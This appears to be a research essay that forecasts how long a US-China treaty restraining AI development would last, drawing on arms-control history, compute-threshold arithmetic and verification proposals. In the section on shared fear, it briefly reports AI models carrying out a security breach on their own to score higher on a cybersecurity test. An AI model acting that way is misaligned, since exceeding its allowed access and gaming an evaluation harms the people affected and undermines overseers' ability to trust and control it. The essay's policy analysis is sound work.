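Some proposals would let development continue at first. One is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory promotes. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and audit every model above it. If they concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Scholefield and colleagues consider American and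 Chinese membership essential.

The provisions do not say how long the treaty or a pause would last, or how a state could leave. A pause would presumably continue until the institutes changed their assessment. This would tie the restrictions more closely to the danger than a fixed date could, but it would give the institutes a lot of power. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. An institute under political pressure could then decline to find an unacceptable risk, and the treaty would stay in force without restraining anyone.

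Under Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040 (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). The agreement would have to survive six years before its most demanding obligation began. It would then come under growing strain, because computing power would keep increasing during the pause and a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the frontier.

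### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It binds only the states that ratify it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has no end date. Under Article 35, any party can leave at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. The convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful AI systems may become. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Easy exit makes sense for such an agreement because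 a state would gain little military or commercial advantage by leaving. For the same reason, even if the convention lasts for decades, it will provide little evidence of how long a limit on AI development would hold.

| | Status | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Proposal | Unlimited, with reviews every three years | Supreme interests, 12 months' notice, surrender of chips |
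| Finke | Proposal | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Extraordinary events, four months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Proposal | Not stated | Not stated |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed treaty | No end date | At any time, with about three months' notice |

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The newer diplomatic initiatives are not binding. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

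The other two initiatives are still plans. Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a global framework for managing AI risks to be agreed within a year. A week later the British prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

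The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI safety, but not to limit AI development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to begin new talks at a summit in Beijing in May. The first session had taken place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) says the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. Both governments' wording on the dialogue and the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains no such limits and no term.

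When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged them to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks leave the scope unclear, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it while building more powerful systems as fast as they liked. Bessent also said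 American companies needed to keep their lead over China, and the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which governments might reach and carry out the proposed agreement. The first includes a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, and the second includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials. The United States and China now have a rough version of each. Negotiations on training limits would begin in the third stage, but neither government has announced such talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

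## How long should an AI restraint agreement be expected to hold?

No AI restraint agreement exists, so any forecast has to be conditional. Suppose the United States and China have signed one and it has taken effect.

### A starting range

The most likely causes of failure for an AI restraint agreement are a shift in power between the two rivals, a new government in one of them, or a third country that catches up. Similar causes ended several of the arms control agreements between rivals, so those agreements are the best reference class. They ended at a rate of about 4.6 percent a year. At that constant rate, an agreement has a 63 percent chance of lasting more than ten years, a 25 percent chance of lasting more than thirty, and a 10 percent chance of lasting more than fifty.

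If an AI restraint agreement were as likely to end as a two-member alliance, at 7 percent a year, it would have a 50 percent chance of lasting 10 years, a 12 percent chance of lasting 30 and a 3 percent chance of lasting 50. These figures are a lower bound. The rate for the full set of 20 prominent arms control agreements, 2.3 percent a year, gives an upper bound of 79, 50 and 32 percent for the same periods. International organizations last much longer, but most of them manage things that their members want to continue.

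The central figures only illustrate what a constant hazard implies, and they are based on just thirteen agreements. Using effective life instead of formal life lowers them slightly, to 61, 23 and 8 percent. Counting only the seven endings in which an essential party left, and omitting Rush–Bagot, raises them to 68, 31 and 14 percent. That count suits a treaty with no expiry date, but it is probably too optimistic, because some governments that let a treaty expire would have left it if it had not expired.

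### What governments and companies would give up

AI's military value is a poor reason to shorten the estimate further. The weapons in the reference class also had military value, so adjusting for it would count it twice.

Commercial value is a better reason to expect an AI agreement to end early. Missile makers lost government orders under the INF Treaty, but no consumer industry depended on the missiles. A cap on AI training would hold back products that companies sell to the public, and those companies would lobby to end it. MIRI adds, in a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, that firms there could undercut firms that pay to comply. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using existing models, so they would lose future growth rather than present revenue. But the gap between what they earned and what they thought they could earn would probably widen every year.

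Muhammad Amir, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), doubts that a freeze would hold at all. He thinks AI diplomacy can borrow red lines and crisis channels from nuclear arms control, but not its means of enforcement, because the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. He notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips. This example shows how a government reacts when a rival tries to hold it back, but it is weaker evidence of how that government would behave under a limit that it had accepted and that also bound its rival.

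Amir prefers rules that each side would want regardless of what the other did, such as human control over lethal force. Those rules would probably last longer, but mainly because they are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that they require little of states beyond what they would do without an agreement.

Countries negotiating a limit on AI also have to agree on who stays ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. An equal cap would still favour whichever country had trained the stronger models before the cap took effect. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, and resentment of the unequal ratio helped to end the naval limits fourteen years later.

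### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A limit on training operations restrains AI only while dangerous systems need more operations than the limit allows. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining many tests into one capability score, C, and relating it to training operations, F:

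C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold.

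If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from F₁ to F₂ is

years = ln(F₁/F₂) ÷ ln g

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves those below 10²² unmonitored. The table illustrates how long it would take for a capability that now needs 10²⁴ operations to need only 10²².

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
|---|---|
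| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years |

The threefold rate is an older estimate, which Scher and colleagues use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses it, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with sixfold algorithmic gains, that would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year.

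The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 needs about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to complete 10²². A capability that required 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began, and so was out of reach for such a cluster, could require only 10²² operations 2.6 years later.

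Progress may also be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous three years. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. The trend reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so it is not a direct estimate of g. But Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A broader index from Epoch AI had already shown capabilities growing almost twice as fast in its latest two years as in the two before.

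Average rates can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut computing needs 7.2-fold on its own. A similar discovery could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

### Can an agreement keep up?

These rates all come from years when companies were free to do research and spent heavily on it. The MIRI draft would ban much of that research, and there is some reason to expect a ban to work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the progress to a few large changes, above all the move to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grows with scale. Researchers confined to small training runs would benefit less from such discoveries and might not recognize them. Ho and colleagues also say that efficiency may improve more slowly at small scales, though they lack the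 data to test this.

If a ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the gap between the two MIRI thresholds would last 11 years instead of less than three. But a ban would not bind countries outside the agreement, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early.

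Governments could instead lower the limit as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant against sixfold annual gains, they would have to divide the limit by six every year. A limit revised every three years could be 216 times too high by the next meeting, while monthly revisions would keep it from being more than about 16 percent too high. Each cut would also put more ordinary computing under inspection, and under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to each cut.

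Measuring capability more directly might avoid some of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that this one misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers teach it to solve problems and write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it. For instance, developers could probably build an extremely capable model that scored badly at predicting ordinary text because it never used the letter Z. The three writers would use such a limit only alongside others. Pachocki's proposal is for companies, but a treaty that replaced a compute limit with a capability limit would have the same problems.

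### Lapses that nobody can undo

A lapse in an AI agreement, like one in arms control, would be hard to reverse, because a developer could keep any prohibited system it had trained and others might copy it. A forecast should therefore count the first serious lapse by an essential party as the end of the agreement, even if the treaty survives. The 4.6 percent rate uses a looser definition, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

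How much higher depends on what the lapse produced. Governments could delete a modestly improved model and take back the chips that ran it. According to MIRI, building even one superintelligent system that its developers could not control would defeat the agreement's purpose.

### More change in each calendar year

Leeds and Savun found that alliances broke more often when the members' power had changed since signing. If AI makes economies and armed forces change twice as fast, ten years could bring as much change as twenty did before. If the hazard doubled to 9.2 percent a year, an agreement would have a 40 percent chance of lasting past ten years and a 6 percent chance of lasting past thirty.

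That is probably too large an adjustment. A working agreement would slow AI, the source of the faster change, and some causes of failure, such as American presidential elections, would not become more frequent even if AI advanced faster. If half the hazard doubled and the other half stayed the same, the total would rise by 50 percent.

### Fear of a common loss

An agreement is easier to keep if each side believes it would endanger itself by breaking it. In July 2026 leading staff at rival companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That month, AI models carried out a security breach on their own to score higher on a cybersecurity test,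 which led OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development. The public seems sympathetic too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slow.

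Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for compliance, shared fear could greatly reduce the chance of detection that an agreement needs. In the earlier example, an attempt to arm had a 40 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the cheater stood to gain 50 units, and inspectors needed an 83 percent chance of catching a failed attempt. If the cheater's fear of losing control of its own system reduced that gain to 30 units, a 17 percent chance would be enough.

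The evidence of such fear comes mostly from American companies and voters, but the agreement would depend on the leaders of two governments, one of whom has publicly opposed global AI rules. The fear could fade if the agreement worked, because there would be fewer alarming incidents. Fear can also undermine the agreement. MIRI describes a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Other states that doubt they can stop it may abandon the agreement and join the race.

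### Chips and inspectors

Very few companies can make the hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the specialized memory. MIRI concludes that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control in the contest with China.

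Controls on chips would address one of the main threats to an agreement between the United States and China, which is that a third country catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably do so within a couple of years. But chip controls do less to keep the two essential parties in the agreement. The United States and its allies dominate the supply chain, so the threat of losing chips would restrain China more than the United States. China is trying to replace each part of that chain, and the present concentration may not last thirty years. Each hidden chip would also become more dangerous as AI development needs less compute.

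Better verification would affect the essential parties more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload on their chips, so that auditors can check what share of their computing goes into making AI more capable. In one example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

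That might be accurate enough for an agreement to slow down, but not for a strict cap. Suppose a company had a million H100-class chips and could misreport the use of 6 percent of them. At the speed assumed above, those 60,000 chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in less than twelve hours. Auditors would also have to find chips that no company had declared.

### Commitments that AI could enforce

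Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make commitments far more durable than any in history. Human institutions drift because their staff die and successors reinterpret the founders' aims. A digital system could store an exact statement of those aims in many places, correct copying errors, and use AI with human-level judgment to apply the aims to new situations. If its aims seemed to have shifted, it could consult or restore an earlier version of itself. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such a system and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years or more.

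Two governments could in principle each inspect the same AI systems and then use them to monitor and enforce their treaty. But an AI restraint agreement would probably ban the systems capable of doing this. The approach also assumes that developers can make such systems reliably pursue the aims they are given, a problem that a pause is supposed to give them time to solve. It is therefore better suited to whatever follows a pause than to the pause itself. Governments might also refuse to create an enforcer that they could never dismiss, because it would keep enforcing the treaty even if the terms proved to be a mistake.

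Even a modest chance of such an arrangement matters for long forecasts. Suppose an agreement has a hazard of 4.6 percent a year for 15 years, and the parties then have a 20 percent chance of making it effectively permanent. Its chance of lasting 50 years rises from 10 to 18 percent, while its chance of lasting 10 years doesn't change.

### An illustrative estimate

The table combines the other adjustments into one unfavourable and one favourable case. The multipliers are my judgments. The 1.5 for faster change comes from the calculation above in which half the hazard doubles.

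| | Unfavourable case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hazard per year | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Commercial value | × 1.3 | × 1 |
| Falling compute needs | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Faster change | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Shared fear | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Chip supply and verification | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| **Adjusted hazard per year** | **13.5%** | **1.6%** |

Averaging the survival chances in these two cases and the unadjusted one, with equal weights, gives the last row below.

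| | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable case | 26% | 2% | 0.1% |
| No adjustment | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| Favourable case | 85% | 62% | 45% |
| Equal-weight average | 58% | 30% | 18% |

The ten-year average is close to the unadjusted figure and would stay between about 40 and 75 percent under any plausible weights. The fifty-year average is much less reliable because 15 of its 18 percentage points come from the favourable case, so it depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks that case is.

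### Do past rates apply at all?

One objection is that superintelligence has no precedent. Governments signed the nuclear treaties after seeing what the weapons could do. Under an AI agreement, they would give up something nobody had built, and their estimates of its value and danger could change sharply. In most models of treaties, the fear of losing future cooperation deters cheating. That fear would do little to deter a government that expected the first superintelligence to settle its rivalry for good.

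Most past agreements between rivals, however, ended for political reasons rather than because of the technology they limited. Japan's army gained power over its civilian politicians, the United States outgrew its rival, and a new American president rejected the Iran deal. Similar things could happen to the parties to any treaty. If such political causes alone produced a hazard of 2 percent a year, an AI agreement that solved every technical problem would still have only a 37 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Anyone who expects an AI agreement to last for generations needs a reason to think ordinary politics would stop threatening it.

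Selection could bias the historical rates in either direction. Rivals mostly signed agreements they could monitor, and an AI agreement might be harder to monitor. But governments would probably accept limits this burdensome only if they were far more frightened of AI than they are now, and that fear might make them more committed than the parties to SALT were. The historical record is most useful for estimating the political part of the hazard, and much less so for the part that depends on algorithms and chips.

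### How long does it need to last?

An agreement meant to buy five to ten years has a reasonable chance of succeeding. The average of the three cases gives a 74 percent chance of lasting five years and a 58 percent chance of lasting ten. A 90 percent chance of lasting ten years would require a hazard of about 1.1 percent a year, the rate for international organizations. A 90 percent chance of lasting fifty years would require about 0.2 percent a year, lower than the rate for any class of agreement covered so far. An agreement meant to hold indefinitely will eventually fail if its hazard is constant and above zero.

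The MIRI draft would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, so the relevant question is whether they would finish before the agreement failed. If the yearly chance of finishing is f and the hazard of failure is h, both constant, the chance that they finish first is

f ÷ (f + h)

| Average time researchers would need | Chance of finishing first (h = 4.6%) |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 68% |
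| 20 years | 52% |
| 40 years | 35% |

AI might speed up alignment research. Anthropic is trying to automate this work, and OpenAI once had a team with that aim. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not solve the problem quickly and might be hard to control.

An agreement that collapses early may still be worth having. With a 4.6 percent chance of collapse each year, an agreement planned for ten years would provide eight years of restraint on average. If safety research accumulates steadily, those eight years would provide most of the benefit of ten. But if developers need a complete solution before they can proceed safely, an agreement that ends two years early could lose much of its benefit.

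### What happens after a collapse?

The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, and Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937. Japan and the United States both began new ones later that year. American naval tonnage grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. Aircraft had kept improving while the limits were in force, which made the carriers of the 1940s far more dangerous than those of the 1920s.

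There is only weak evidence that the treaties caused a surge in shipbuilding after they ended. The tonnage figures mix warships with auxiliary ships and contain large errors. Most of the American growth came while the country was preparing for war or fighting one, and the other great powers' fleets show no clear sign of a similar surge, except perhaps Italy's. Governments would have built many of those ships in wartime even without the earlier treaties. The naval case shows that construction can restart quickly, but not that navies ended up larger than they would have been without the treaties.

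AI developers could make up some of the lost progress after a pause, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during it. Suppose that for ten years chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year despite the ban. A training run with the same budget would then be worth about 800 times as much computing as before. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is a gain of 1.1 capability units, or about two years of progress at the rate they measured in 2025. A ten-year pause would leave AI about eight years behind its earlier course, but developers could make those two years of progress in a single step once the pause ended.

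Larger budgets would make the step bigger. A collapse would also make caution harder, since each government would suspect that the other had prepared for it. A failed agreement leaves the world safer than no agreement only if the benefit of the extra time it provided outweighs the harm of a more sudden and hostile race at the end.

### What this means for drafting

A single ten-year term would suit an agreement meant to restrain AI for ten years, since it would need no renewal. For an agreement meant to last decades, having no end date is better than a series of short terms, if governments will sign one. Five-year terms need five renewals to reach thirty years. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance, only about a third of such agreements will last that long, even if none breaks down during a term.

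A state that leaves should lose whatever would let it race ahead, which is why the MIRI draft requires the surrender of chips. Scher and colleagues also consider a harsher version in which members decommission their chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that still had its data centres could move quickly. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it preserves existing uses of AI. It is easier to sign but gives the other parties less time to react if the agreement fails.

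Limits on computing need a procedure that can update them within months. Under the MIRI draft, if the council cannot agree on a new limit, the old one stays in place and gradually becomes too loose. Negotiators could instead have the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments voted to hold it, though a government that disliked the schedule and could not get it changed might leave.

The parties should also plan for the limits to end, whether through success or failure. They could agree in advance to raise a cap tenfold a year instead of removing it all at once. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations would then take three years, with inspections continuing throughout. No clause could force a government to follow that schedule after a hostile exit, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT I limits for nine years after they expired.

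Emergency communication should not depend on limits on AI. Wu reported that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, in addition to their planned channel for AI incidents. Keeping both arrangements legally separate from any future limits could let the two governments continue using them if the limits fail.
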